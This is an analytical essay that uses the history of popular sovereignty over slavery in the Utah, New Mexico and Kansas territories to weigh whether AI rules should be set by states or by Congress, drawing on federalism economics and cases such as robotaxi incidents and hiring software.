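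The code lost its purpose when the southern states seceded. In December 1861 New Mexico's legislature repealed it within two days, by 9 to 1 in the upper house and 22 to 0 in the lower. Congress banned slavery in all the territories the next year, which also ended the system in Utah.

New Mexico's settlers had the legal right to decide about slavery, but members of Congress from other states effectively secured the decision they wanted by promising help. The federal government has tried a similar method on AI with the December 2025 executive order, which puts some states' broadband money at risk. If a state weakens its AI law to keep the money, the change is little evidence of what its residents want.

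### Kansas and its elections

Douglas said that his Kansas-Nebraska Act applied the principle of 1850 to new land. Nicole Etcheson (2004), in *The Great Principle of Self-Government*, shows that the act gave settlers more power than those in Utah or New Mexico had. Territorial laws no longer went to Congress for approval, and the legislature could override the governor's veto. Kansas was therefore a fuller trial of local choice, but Congress again failed to say whether a territory could exclude slavery before it became a state.

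Many settlers came to Kansas mainly for land, but popular sovereignty made every newcomer a potential vote on slavery, and organizations on both sides tried to influence who came. The New England Emigrant Aid Company helped antislavery settlers move there. Missouri, a slave state, lay just across the border. According to an 1855 census, Missourians made up 46.5% of the population of Kansas and New Englanders 4.3%. Almost a third came from the mid-Atlantic states and the region around the Great Lakes and the Ohio River.

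Kansas elected its first legislature in March 1855. A census taken for the election had found 2,905 eligible voters, but officials counted more than 6,000 votes, most of them for proslavery candidates. A congressional investigation later found that almost 5,000 were fraudulent. Organized groups of armed Missourians had crossed the border for the day and frightened antislavery settlers away from the polls. Some of the Missourians voted repeatedly after swapping hats and coats.

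The fraud was easier because people disagreed about who counted as a resident. Governor Andrew Reeder had announced that a voter must "dwell here" when he voted. But on the frontier, election officials often accepted a man's intention to settle as enough, and many Missourians had already marked out land claims in Kansas. According to a handbill addressed to them, anyone in the territory on election day could vote unless he had set a date for going home. One man cast a vote on behalf of his nine-year-old son, whom he expected to live in Kansas one day. Missourians answered complaints by saying that easterners had also voted and then left, and some had, including a group from Pennsylvania.

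Reeder ordered new elections in some districts, but the legislature refused to seat the antislavery men who won them. It then passed a severe slave code. One proslavery leader, Benjamin Stringfellow, boasted that Kansas now protected slave property better than any state did.

Settlers who wanted Kansas to be a free state refused to obey what they called the "bogus" legislature. They wrote a constitution at Topeka, chose a governor and asked Congress to admit Kansas as a state. President Franklin Pierce acknowledged "irregularities" in the election but treated the legislature as lawful and the Topeka government as close to treason. Both groups claimed to represent the people of Kansas, and each said the other would reduce it to slavery.

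Fighting broke out in Kansas and was worst in 1856. An official commission guessed in 1859 that more than 200 people had died in about thirteen months, and many historians repeated the figure. *How Bloody Was Bleeding Kansas?* (Watts, 1995) used the records to count 157 violent deaths from all causes between 1854 and statehood in 1861. It attributed 56 of them mainly to politics or slavery, 38 of those in 1856. Those 56 included 30 proslavery and 24 antislavery people, so both sides did some of the killing.

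Watts's total depends on judgments about motive. He left out the Marais des Cygnes massacre of 1858, in which a proslavery band shot eleven captives and killed five, because he thought the leader wanted revenge on his former neighbors. He also thought slavery or politics might have contributed significantly to 25 of the deaths he classed as nonpolitical. Adding those 25 would raise the total to 81, still far below 200.

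The proslavery capital at Lecompton and the antislavery town of Lawrence had almost no political killings. Killings were most common in the countryside between them, where the two sides lived as neighbors.

### The Lecompton constitution

Etcheson argues that the dispute over a constitution in 1857 and 1858 exposed more of popular sovereignty's problems than the fighting did. Free-state settlers were a majority by then, but they feared another fraud and boycotted the election of delegates to a constitutional convention at Lecompton. The proslavery delegates who won drafted a constitution that protected slavery.

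President James Buchanan's governor, Robert Walker, had promised that Kansans would vote on the result. The convention did hold a vote, but the ballot gave no way to reject the constitution. Voters could choose it "with slavery" or "without slavery", and the second option banned only future imports, so anyone already enslaved in Kansas would remain so. Kansans voted on the constitution three times in less than eight months:

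| Date | Choice | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 1857 | The constitution with slavery or "without" it | Free-state voters boycotted | "With slavery" won by more than 6,000 to fewer than 600 |
| January 4, 1858 | The constitution in either form, or no constitution | Proslavery voters boycotted | "No constitution" won by 10,226 to 162 |
| August 2, 1858 | Accept the constitution and a land grant, or wait for statehood | Both sides | Rejected by 11,300 to 1,788 |

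The January count comes from William Freehling's *The Road to Disunion* (2007), which also estimates that only about 200 enslaved people lived in Kansas. Together, the first two votes suggested that most Kansans opposed the constitution. Buchanan nevertheless sent it to Congress, calling the convention's proceedings "fair and regular on their face". His southern supporters argued that the will of the people could be known only through legal procedures, and that the free-state settlers had chosen not to use them.

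Douglas broke with the president over this. He thought the constitution violated popular sovereignty because Kansans had never had a chance to reject it. Congress eventually provided for the third vote in a bill from William English of Indiana. Kansans would receive public land if they accepted the constitution and face an indefinite wait for statehood if they refused. They rejected it by more than six to one.

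In 1859 a new Kansas legislature voted to abolish slavery in the territory, but the governor, another presidential appointee, refused to sign the bill. The next year the House voted 134 to 73 to admit Kansas under a free-state constitution, but southern senators delayed its admission. Kansas became a state in January 1861, after several southern states had seceded and their senators had left the Senate.

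### Why only Kansas had a war over slavery

Utah, New Mexico and Kansas differed more clearly in how much outsiders had at stake and how easily they could intervene than in the number of people enslaved. That number was small in all three, so it does not explain their different outcomes.

| | Utah | New Mexico | Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized | 1850 | 1850 | 1854 |
| Black people in slavery | At most 87 | At most about 50 | About 200 |
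| First law on slavery | Service act, 1852 | Slave code, 1859 | Slave code, 1855 |
| Nearby slave state | None | Texas, but mostly distant | Missouri, next to the main settlements |
| Outsiders' main role | Congress could grant statehood | Southern congressmen offered support | Missourians crossed over to vote |
| Political violence over slavery before 1861 | None of note | None of note | About 56 killings |

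Slaveholders in western Missouri worried that a free Kansas would encourage the people they held to escape or rebel. These Missourians could also reach a Kansas polling place in a day or so. Settlers were arriving quickly, so Kansas might soon become a state with two senators, and politicians in both the North and South expected those votes to matter. Nobody expected Utah or New Mexico to become a slave state with many slaves.

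During the secession crisis, members of Congress showed how little they feared slavery in New Mexico. In early 1861 some moderates proposed admitting it as a state with its slave code, to reassure southerners who wanted to stay in the Union. Abraham Lincoln disliked the idea but wrote on February 1 that he cared little about New Mexico if slavery could spread no further. The bill failed in the House.

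Utah's settlers attracted almost no attention over slavery but came close to war with the federal government over their church's political power and its practice of polygamy. Reviews in History's *Unpopular Sovereignty*, a review of a book by the historian Brent Rogers, describes how Buchanan sent troops in 1857 to remove Young as governor. *Brent Rogers, UNPOPULAR SOVEREIGNTY* (Park, 2017) reports that Rogers considers Utah a "key battleground" over popular sovereignty. The land, the people and the law were the same in both disputes, but many more outsiders objected to polygamy and church rule than to a service act they had never heard of.

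### Three explanations for the failure in Kansas

Vague voting rules are the simplest of several reasons historians have offered for the failure in Kansas. Etcheson agrees that a better-drafted law would have prevented some of the conflict. A fixed period of residence and a proper voter list would have made the fraud of 1855 much harder. An honest count might have produced a legislature that both sides accepted, though so many of the real settlers were Missourians that nobody can be sure who would have won.

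Vague rules explain less of what happened at Lecompton. The convention deliberately gave voters no option to reject the constitution, and President Buchanan supported it after more than 10,000 people had voted against it. Clearer rules about residence would not have stopped a president and a party from backing a result they preferred.

The historian David Potter, whom Etcheson cites, blamed the repeal of the Missouri Compromise line. He distinguished popular sovereignty from the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which he argued had discredited the doctrine by making it "a device for opening free territory to slavery". Congress had left the question of slavery open in 1850, but in 1854 it removed a ban that northerners had relied on for more than thirty years. This helps explain why so many of them saw the new law as an attack and why the Republican Party formed to oppose it.

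Nebraska is a problem for both explanations. The same act organized it, with the same repeal and equally vague rules, but it had no war. Few people expected slavery there, and most of its early settlers lived across the river from Iowa, a free state. The repeal and the rules may have been necessary for the violence in Kansas, but they were not enough to cause it on their own.

Etcheson gives most weight to a conflict between majority rule and rights. Many southerners believed that the Constitution protected their property in every territory. One wrote in 1854 that a ban on slavery would violate that protection whether Congress imposed the ban or northern settlers voted for it. Many northerners, including Lincoln, thought that no majority could have the right to enslave anyone. Douglas expected both groups to accept the result of a vote because he considered self-government the highest principle,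 but people have little reason to accept a vote that they believe has taken away a basic right.

This explains why the quarrel persisted better than the other two accounts do. After the vote of August 1858, it was clear what most Kansans wanted. Southern Democrats responded by demanding that Congress protect slavery in the territories, and northern Democrats refused. The party split over the issue in 1860, although local choice was supposed to have removed it from national politics.

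But Etcheson goes too far in calling the episode "the failure of self-government itself". The same Kansans governed themselves in many other matters, and their majority eventually got the constitution it wanted. The rights conflict existed wherever one person claimed to own another, including Utah and New Mexico, where it did not lead to war. It became violent where each side had enough people nearby to fight and enough to gain from winning.

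Four territories are too few to prove this explanation, especially since they differed in many ways, including climate, population, date of settlement and the strength of local leaders. A single church dominated Utah, which may have kept disputes over slavery from spreading there. In Kansas, quarrels over land claims made some of the political violence worse. Historians cannot test whether honest elections in 1855 or a greater distance from Missouri would have kept the peace in Kansas.

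The cases are more useful for disproving general claims. Utah, New Mexico and Nebraska show that letting settlers decide on slavery did not always lead to violence. Kansas and New Mexico show that it did not reliably keep the question out of Congress, although Douglas's committee had said this was the purpose of the 1850 settlement. The absence of violence is also poor evidence that a local choice was a good one. Slavery caused less trouble for politicians in New Mexico than in Kansas partly because the people it harmed there were few, could not vote and could not testify against their owners.

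## Where the comparison with slavery breaks down

Slavery never spread far in New Mexico, but the slave code was no less cruel to the few dozen people it covered. Leaving their fate to local voters would have been wrong even if nobody outside the territory had felt any effect. By contrast, the usual case for national AI rules rests mostly on harm that crosses borders.

The two cases differ in other ways too, and some of the differences help the case for local AI rules while others hurt it.

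| Slavery in the territories | AI deployment rules | Effect on the case for local rules |
|---|---|---|
| The people it harmed most lived there but could not vote | Most affected residents can vote, but children and noncitizens usually cannot | Stronger, except where voters gain by harming people who cannot vote |
| Congress created the territorial governments and could cancel their laws | States have powers of their own, and cities have what their states grant | Stronger for states, about the same for cities |
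| A new state could entrench slavery in its constitution | A legislature can amend a rule but cannot always undo the harm | Stronger where the harm is reversible |
| Slaveholders had to move people | Anyone can copy software | Weaker |
| The harm was well known | Many of the risks are uncertain | Stronger where a trial is safe and someone measures the results |

### Affected people who cannot vote

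Lincoln's objection that the settlers were governing people without their consent reflects what political theorists call the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, define it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, compare it with a principle that gives a vote to everyone subject to the law.

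An enslaved man in Santa Fe had a claim to a say in territorial law both because it bound him and because it affected him. A voter in Maine who lost influence when a slave state joined the Union had a claim only under the all-affected principle, since no territorial law bound him. Complaints about spillovers are like the Maine voter's, whereas the enslaved man would have had a complaint even if slavery in the territory had affected no one outside it.

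Douglas's committee wanted to leave the decision about slavery to the people "immediately interested" in it, meaning the settlers. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that living close together was only ever a rough sign of how often and how deeply people affect each other. By that measure, nobody had a better claim to vote on slavery than the people the settlers enslaved.

The all-affected principle would be unworkable if taken literally. The political scientist Robert Dahl pointed out that schools and zoning affect different people in the same city, so each decision might need its own electorate. Fung and Gray suggest using the principle more modestly, as a "democratic tripwire". Harm to people who had no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, though the remedy may not be a vote.

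For AI rules, the investigation should cover whether voters gain from the harm. Slaveholders gained directly from slavery, and the people they enslaved could not vote. Children cannot vote either, but their parents can, and few parents benefit when a chatbot harms their child. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New York's governor signed a law on October 28 that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks with anyone under 18, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). California passed a law in September that requires chatbot operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026).

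States have protected children even though children cannot vote. But New York's law does not help a child in a state that has passed no such law. That is a good reason to set a national minimum standard, but a poor reason to block New York's law.

Noncitizens are in a weaker position because they can't vote legislators out. Suppose a state saves taxpayers money by buying cheap software to look for fraud in benefit claims, and many noncitizens lose their benefits because the software handles foreign names badly and wrongly flags them. This is closer to the situation in the territories, where enslaved people had no vote on slavery, though the harm is far smaller.

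Giving the decision to Congress would not give these immigrants a vote. Federal law bars noncitizens from voting in federal elections, but a few places, such as Takoma Park in Maryland, let them vote for the city council. The courts have also protected them better against states than against Congress. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 forbids states to deny any person equal protection of the laws, and in 1971 the Supreme Court used it to strike down state laws that withheld welfare from lawful immigrants. In 1976 the Court let Congress restrict their access to Medicare.

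Enslaved people could not vote for territorial legislatures or for Congress. The Thirteenth Amendment protected them in 1865 by taking the decision about slavery away from every legislature, national and local. Where people cannot vote, the better remedy is often a right they can enforce in court against any government.

Most adults whom software scores for a job or a loan can vote, but voting does little to help someone who is scored wrongly. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should be able to deliberate about the data and goals of systems that affect loans and university admissions, and about the means of redress. It is right to include redress, because redress is what a rejected applicant needs most.

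Under Colorado's new AI law, a person who gets an unfavorable decision must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a "meaningful human review", according to 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report. But individuals cannot sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 most companies will have 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. Crenshaw notes that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

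Nobody can enforce these rights until the court order against enforcement ends. A local rule can therefore leave people with a vote but no practical way to contest a decision. A national rule without a right to sue would have the same defect.

### Where states and cities get their power

Congress could cancel a territory's law for any reason, but it has no such power over a state. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Haskins argued in the Washington Examiner that no provision of the Constitution lets Congress prohibit all state regulation of a new technology. Gonzalez and colleagues thought the ten-year moratorium was "likely at odds" with the amendment.

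Haskins goes too far, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce and its valid laws override conflicting state ones. However, in 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that told states not to authorize sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate private businesses and override state law in doing so, but may not give orders to state legislatures. Congress would therefore have to draft a bar on state AI laws carefully. Frazier accepts in Notice & Comment, the Yale regulation blog, that states have extensive powers, but stresses that these "end at their respective borders".

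The difference helps states much more than cities. Oregon's legislature could override Portland's ban on facial recognition without asking Congress. The 2025 moratorium would have applied to every "state or political subdivision".

The democratic argument for local control, however, was stronger for the territories than it is for states today. Settlers in a territory had no voting member of Congress, so they could fairly complain that a national ban on slavery came from other people's representatives. Voters in Colorado elect two senators and eight representatives, so they have a share in making a federal AI law even if they dislike it.

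### Reversible rules and irreversible harm

Statehood made a choice about slavery hard to undo. Congress could no longer cancel the state's laws, and the state's constitution could protect slavery against later majorities. The Lecompton constitution, for example, would have forbidden any amendment affecting the ownership of slaves. A territory could reverse its choice more easily, as New Mexico's legislature did when it repealed its slave code in two days.

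A state can correct a mistake in its AI rules, which strengthens the case for making them locally. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any company had to comply with it, and the attorney general's office revised its draft rules within two months.

But amending a rule does not always undo the harm. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's risks with those of nuclear technology because both can have irreversible global effects. A city that regrets allowing cameras in shops can order the owners to switch them off, but a state that lets a developer publish a dangerous model's files can't recall copies people have downloaded. Reversibility is therefore a reason to leave rules about the cameras to local governments, but not rules about releasing the model.

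The ease of copying AI models makes this worse. A slaveholder who wanted to take slavery to New Mexico had to bring people hundreds of miles and risk losing them if a court upheld the old Mexican ban. Distance and legal doubt kept many slaveholders away, which limited the effect of a permissive local law. Neither is much of an obstacle to software. Frazier and Thierer point out in their R Street article that a finished model consists of files with no fixed location.

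That is a bigger problem for local rules on who may release a model than for rules on how someone uses one in a particular place. A landlord in Denver may use software that runs in Virginia, but the apartment and the tenant are in Denver, and Colorado can regulate how the landlord chooses between applicants.

### Known harms and uncertain ones

Americans could know what slavery did to people without a trial in Kansas. It had existed in the country for two centuries, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from it, published a widely read account of his life in 1845. Southern defenders such as Calhoun called it "a positive good", but the dispute was mainly about whether slavery was right. The main factual uncertainty was whether it would take hold in the West.

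With AI, legislators often don't know how large a harm is or which rule would reduce it. It is unclear, for example, whether age checks will keep children away from harmful chatbots, or how often a human reviewer will catch a bad score from an AI system. This uncertainty makes local experiments more valuable.

Suppose a rule is equally likely to help or to hurt, and would be worth +10 or −10 to each of fifty equal states. If Congress applies it everywhere and keeps it, the expected value is 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 500 = 0. If one state tries it first, and the others copy it only if it works, the expected value is 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 10 = 245, ignoring the delay. The gain comes entirely from learning whether the rule works before the other states adopt it. If everyone already knows that a rule is harmful, as with a law permitting slavery, there is nothing to learn and the trial can only do damage.

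The calculation assumes that a failed trial hurts only one state and that other states can tell whether the rule worked. If a failure would hurt all fifty states, the expected value falls back to zero. New York City's hiring law shows how easily the second assumption can fail, since nobody knows whether the law made hiring fairer. Congress could also pay for a trial in one state, so uncertainty is a stronger argument for experiments than for local authority. Uncertainty also doesn't justify waiting where the harm is already clear, as with fake intimate images.

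### How writers on abortion have used the comparison

In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973, and left the question to legislatures. In April 2024 Donald Trump took the position that the states should decide (Putterman, 2024, *Tracking Trump’s abortion position*). Several conservative writers then compared him to Douglas.

In *The Party of Lincoln Resurrects the Corpse of Stephen Douglas* (2024), published in the conservative quarterly Claremont Review of Books, Helprin accused Trump of evading a moral question by reviving a "specious doctrine". Helprin conceded that abortion lacks the "absolute binary of slavery", because in some pregnancies doctors cannot save both the mother and the child. By contrast, The Federalist's *On Abortion, Donald Trump Goes The Way Of Stephen A. Douglas* (2024) argued that the logic of the slavery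 debate "applies entirely" to abortion. Salvo's *Understanding the Old Slavery Debate Is More Important than Ever* summed up popular sovereignty as "Our state, our choice" and treated the bloodshed in Kansas as a warning.

Others drew different lessons from the same history. Haake's *Trump's Civil War comments are as ignorant as letting the states decide* defended abortion rights by arguing that the Civil War had settled that "basic liberties can't vary by state". The Western Journal claimed that Trump was following Lincoln, who had put saving the Union ahead of ending slavery. National Review advised abortion opponents to study the caution of the Republicans of 1860, who tried to reassure the South that they would leave slavery alone where it existed.

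The history cannot show which of these writers is right. Each began with a view about whether the fetus or the pregnant woman holds the decisive right, and based the comparison with slavery on that view. Skeel and Statz, in *Abortion Politics After Dobbs*, observe that both sides can compare their cause with the struggle against racial oppression.

Unlike the dispute over slavery, disputes over AI rules are rarely about who counts as a person with rights. Everyone in the debate accepts that children, immigrants and job applicants do. They disagree mostly about how serious a harm is, what would prevent it and what prevention would cost, and evidence can help with all three. A writer who calls someone "the Douglas of AI" would first need to show that the rule in question denies somebody a basic right.

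### Whether historical analogies mislead

Frazier and Thierer complain that legislators and judges "often get things wrong" by treating AI like pencils or pork. But their own article relies on a case about trucks and on the Articles of Confederation, so their objection is to analogies that favor state regulation rather than to historical comparisons in general.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers think of AI as a tool and miss how it shapes society in ways no one fully predicts or controls. The comparison with 1850 mostly avoids this trap because it is about who should make the rules and does not depend on what AI is. But slavery carries so much moral weight that the comparison may lead readers to condemn a local rule by association. RAND found that people were already using analogies for AI to justify ways of governing it, and compared AI with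 four earlier technologies to see where the similarities hold.

The most useful defense of such comparisons comes from research on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this field admit that they have only one case and cannot rerun it under another policy. Critics add that nuclear material is physical and easier to detect, while AI is software with many ordinary uses.

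Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, because much of its value does not depend on close similarity. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people take seriously, and show which past mistakes to avoid. Differences can also be informative. If a nuclear policy worked only because inspectors could find uranium, a legislator can learn that an AI policy would have to work without a similarly detectable material. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends using historical cases, but cautions that no two are "ever entirely parallel".

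The 1850s are more useful as a warning for AI policy than as a model. A local majority has no right to impose a grave harm on people who cannot vote or otherwise defend themselves, even if the harm stays within its borders. The warning applies to any AI rule that lets voters benefit from such a harm, whether a city, a state or Congress adopts it. Most AI rules do not, so the wrong of slavery is no reason for Congress to set them instead of a state or city.

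## When spillovers outweigh local fit

Kansas had a war over slavery partly because its choice mattered so much to people across the Missouri border. But nearly every local decision has some effect on neighboring places, and Congress can't take over all of them. Neither Lincoln nor Douglas offered a way to measure how local a matter was. Economists have since developed one, mostly while studying parks, schools and pollution.

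### Oates's decentralization theorem

In 1972 the American economist Wallace Oates set out conditions under which local governments do at least as well as a national one. His decentralization theorem concerns public goods, meaning services such as street lighting that everyone in an area shares. It has four conditions:

- Everyone who benefits from the service lives in the jurisdiction that provides it, so there are no spillovers.
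- The service costs the same whether a local or a national government provides it.
- Each local government chooses the best level for its own residents.
- The national government has to provide the same level everywhere.

The proof is that a town will choose the national level if that level is best for it, and otherwise can choose a better one, which the national government can't do.

Portland's ban on facial recognition in shops comes close to meeting these conditions, but tests of whether a new AI model can break into computers do not, because the people at risk live everywhere and one good test can serve all fifty states. Running fifty separate tests would cost about fifty times as much.

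When there are spillovers, the theorem no longer settles the matter, and somebody has to weigh the spillovers against local fit. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as balancing two inefficiencies: national provision is too uniform, and local governments ignore benefits that cross their borders.

### How a national legislature can also choose badly

Oates compared local governments with a national planner who wanted the best for everyone but could offer only one level of service. In *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (1999), Besley and Coate questioned both assumptions. National governments build different roads and parks in different places, so they need not be uniform. And if a well-meaning planner could treat each district differently, local control would have no advantage. Besley and Coate concluded that any case for local control had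 to come from the way legislatures behave.

In their model, two districts each elect a representative, and taxpayers in both share the cost of whatever the legislature provides. In an uncooperative legislature, chance decides which representative holds power, much as it may decide who ends up in a bare majority. If there are no spillovers, the losing district gets none of the service, and the winner's district gets twice as much as it would have bought for itself because the losing district pays half the bill.

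In a cooperative legislature, members try to please both districts. Voters know that their representative will compromise, so they elect someone who likes spending more than they do, and both districts overspend.

Spillovers reduce these problems because a representative with power will pay for a service in the other district if his own voters benefit from it. Besley and Coate therefore found that national control does better only when spillovers are large enough, even if the two districts are identical. Under Oates's assumptions, any spillover would favor national control of identical districts. The spillovers must be larger still if the legislature is uncooperative, and if the districts want very different things, national control can do worse even at the largest spillover the model allows.

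AI rules cost the treasury little, so the temptation to spend other people's taxes is weaker than with roads. But whoever controls Congress can still write a national rule to suit their own states or supporters. It would be a mistake to compare the AI laws states have passed with the federal law an ideal Congress would pass.

### An illustration with two states

A simple model shows how spillovers trade off against local fit. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers.

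Let s be the strictness of a state's AI rule. The rule brings a total benefit of a × s, counting everyone it protects, wherever they live. It costs s²/2, so each further step costs more than the last, as it would if people took the cheap precautions first. The net benefit is

a·s − s²/2

which is largest when s = a.

If a share k of the benefit falls outside the state, a state government that counts only the benefit to its own residents maximizes (1 − k)·a·s − s²/2, so it chooses s = (1 − k)a. Its rule is too weak by ka, and the country loses (ka)²/2. For example, if a is 10 and half the benefit falls outside, the state chooses 5 and the loss is 12.5, a quarter of the net benefit of 50 that the best rule would have brought.

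Under a uniform rule, Congress counts the benefits to everyone in the country but sets one level for states that need different ones. If it chooses the average value of a, each state loses half the squared distance between its own a and the average, so the average loss is half the variance of a.

Two similar states might have a = 6 and a = 10. A uniform rule of 8 misses by 2 in each state, for a loss of 2²/2 = 2. The average loss under local rules is 34k², so the uniform rule does better once k exceeds about 0.24. If the states are very different, with a = 2 and a = 14, the uniform rule misses by 6 in each, for a loss of 18. The average loss under local rules is then 50k², so the uniform rule does better only once k exceeds 0.6. The more the states differ, the larger the spillover must be before a uniform rule does better despite its poor fit.

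The seriousness of the harm does not change these thresholds. If every a were ten times as large, all the losses would be a hundred times as large, but the uniform rule would still have the smaller loss at the same values of k. A more severe harm increases the loss from giving the decision to the wrong government, but doesn't help identify which government that is.

The next table gives the average loss for the two similar states under several arrangements.

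| Arrangement | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules only | 0.34 | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| National floor of 6 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| National floor of 8 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform rule of 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No rules anywhere | 34 | 34 | 34 |

When k is 0.1, a low floor is best because it raises the more lenient state's standard without changing the stricter state's. When k is 0.5, local rules produce a loss of 8.5, compared with 4 for a floor of 6 and 2 for a uniform rule of 8. But a floor of 8 does at least as well as the uniform rule in every column, because it lets a state adopt a stricter rule when it has good reason to. If a stricter rule burdens only the state that adopts it, Congress gains nothing by forbidding it.

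The last row corresponds to the 2025 moratorium. Local rules would perform that badly only if all of the benefit fell outside the state.

Besley and Coate's warning also applies here. If the stricter state controls Congress and sets the uniform rule at 10 to suit itself, the average loss rises from 2 to 4. The loss is the same if the more lenient state sets it at 6. In either case, the uniform rule beats local rules only when k exceeds about 0.34.

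A uniform rule can also help the country but hurt one state. Suppose that k is 0.3 and that each state's spillover lands on the other. Moving from local rules to a uniform rule of 8 raises the two states' combined net benefit from 61.9 to 64. One state rises from 32.1 to 38.4, but the state with a = 6 falls from 29.8 to 25.6 because it has to comply with a much stricter rule than it wants. Its senators would have a sensible reason to vote no. When k is 0.5, both states gain from the uniform rule.

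### When outsiders pay the cost

So far, the burden of a rule has fallen entirely on the state that made it. Frazier worries about states that protect their own residents but put the burden on people elsewhere. His example from before the Constitution is New York's entrance and clearance fee for ships passing through its waters. His modern example is a state rule that makes a developer retrain a model for the whole country.

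If a share m of the cost falls outside the state and all the benefit stays at home, the state maximizes a·s − (1 − m)·s²/2 and chooses s = a/(1 − m), which is too strict. With a = 10 and m = 0.2, the state chooses 12.5 and the country loses about 3.1. For the two similar states, a uniform rule of 8 beats local rules once m exceeds about 0.2. A national floor of 8 would not correct the error in the state with a = 10, because that state's rule is already above the floor. The case for preemption that forbids stricter state rules therefore depends on exported compliance costs. The Constitution limits how far a state can export these costs, but a state can obey those limits and still make its rule too strict.

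A rule can export both benefits and costs. If k is the share of benefits exported and m the share of costs, the state chooses s = (1 − k)a/(1 − m). When the two shares are equal, the errors cancel out and the state happens to pick the right level. California's law on frontier developers probably exports a great deal of both, since it may prevent an accident that would have hurt people anywhere and may raise prices for customers anywhere. But many of the developers are in California, where they employ staff and pay taxes. If a larger share of the costs than of the benefits stays in the state, its law will tend to be too weak, which is the opposite of Frazier's worry. Frazier could reply that the largest cost is the delay of useful AI for everyone else, in which case m might be larger than k, but nobody has good numbers for either share.

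### Noise, water and robotaxis

To use this reasoning, a legislator has to estimate k for an actual harm, that is, how much of the harm prevented by a stricter rule would have fallen on people outside the state.

Noise from a data center's fans and generators is a very local harm. Chandler, Arizona, tightened its zoning rules for data centers in 2022 after residents complained about the noise, and people in Tucson, a hundred miles away, had no reason to object. A data center permit is a zoning decision, not a deployment rule, but it marks the low end of the range of spillovers. Even noise can cross a border, though. xAI built a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and powers it partly with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where residents have complained about the noise.

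The effects on water spread further. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers of all kinds consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that the power plants supplying them consumed another 211 billion. The cooling water comes from a river or aquifer that another state may share. The power plant may be hundreds of miles away, so a county that counts only the water piped into the data center misses most of the total.

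Robotaxi crashes also look local, because the people a car hits are on the same street as the car. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 crashes involving the robotaxi company Waymo in four US metropolitan areas over about 116 million miles, between five and six per million miles. Many of these crashes are minor. Jang cites an insurance study in which Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, around 90% fewer than human drivers in the same areas. If that advantage holds, a city that keeps robotaxis out may make its streets less safe, mostly for its own residents.

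Much of the information that a city's regulators need about future crashes comes from other cities. Jang's method for pricing insurance in a city combines the city's own crash record with the record of all the cities together, and it gave the city's own record a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46. Even in places where Waymo had driven millions of miles, most of the useful information came from elsewhere. Each software release also changes how the cars drive, so old records go out of date. However, Jang allows that software trained mainly on Phoenix's streets might do worse at San Francisco's denser intersections, which is a reason for a city to monitor its own roads.

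Because every car runs similar software, a fault can appear in several cities at once. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in both Atlanta and Austin, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The company issued a software fix in 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after it said the fix was fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions. In November 2026, the national road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A national regulator can spot a pattern like this sooner than Atlanta or Austin can alone.

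Local action can also help people elsewhere. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Days after the ban, the company filed two national recalls, one of them to stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

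Passengers in Phoenix lost their freeway rides because of a California order, and they will share the benefit if the software improves. The value of k for a robotaxi rule depends on what the rule does. A speed limit near schools mainly protects people nearby, while an order that leads to better software protects people in all fifteen metropolitan areas where Waymo operates.

### Hiring software and election deepfakes

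Most people who apply for a job in Denver live near Denver, so a biased hiring tool there mainly hurts Coloradans. Remote jobs are an exception, but a larger complication is that employers in many states buy the same software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, says more than a hundred employers rejected him after he applied through systems run by the software company Workday. In May 2025 a federal court in California let him invite other applicants over forty, anywhere in the country, to join his age discrimination case. The order did not decide whether the software was biased. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period at issue.

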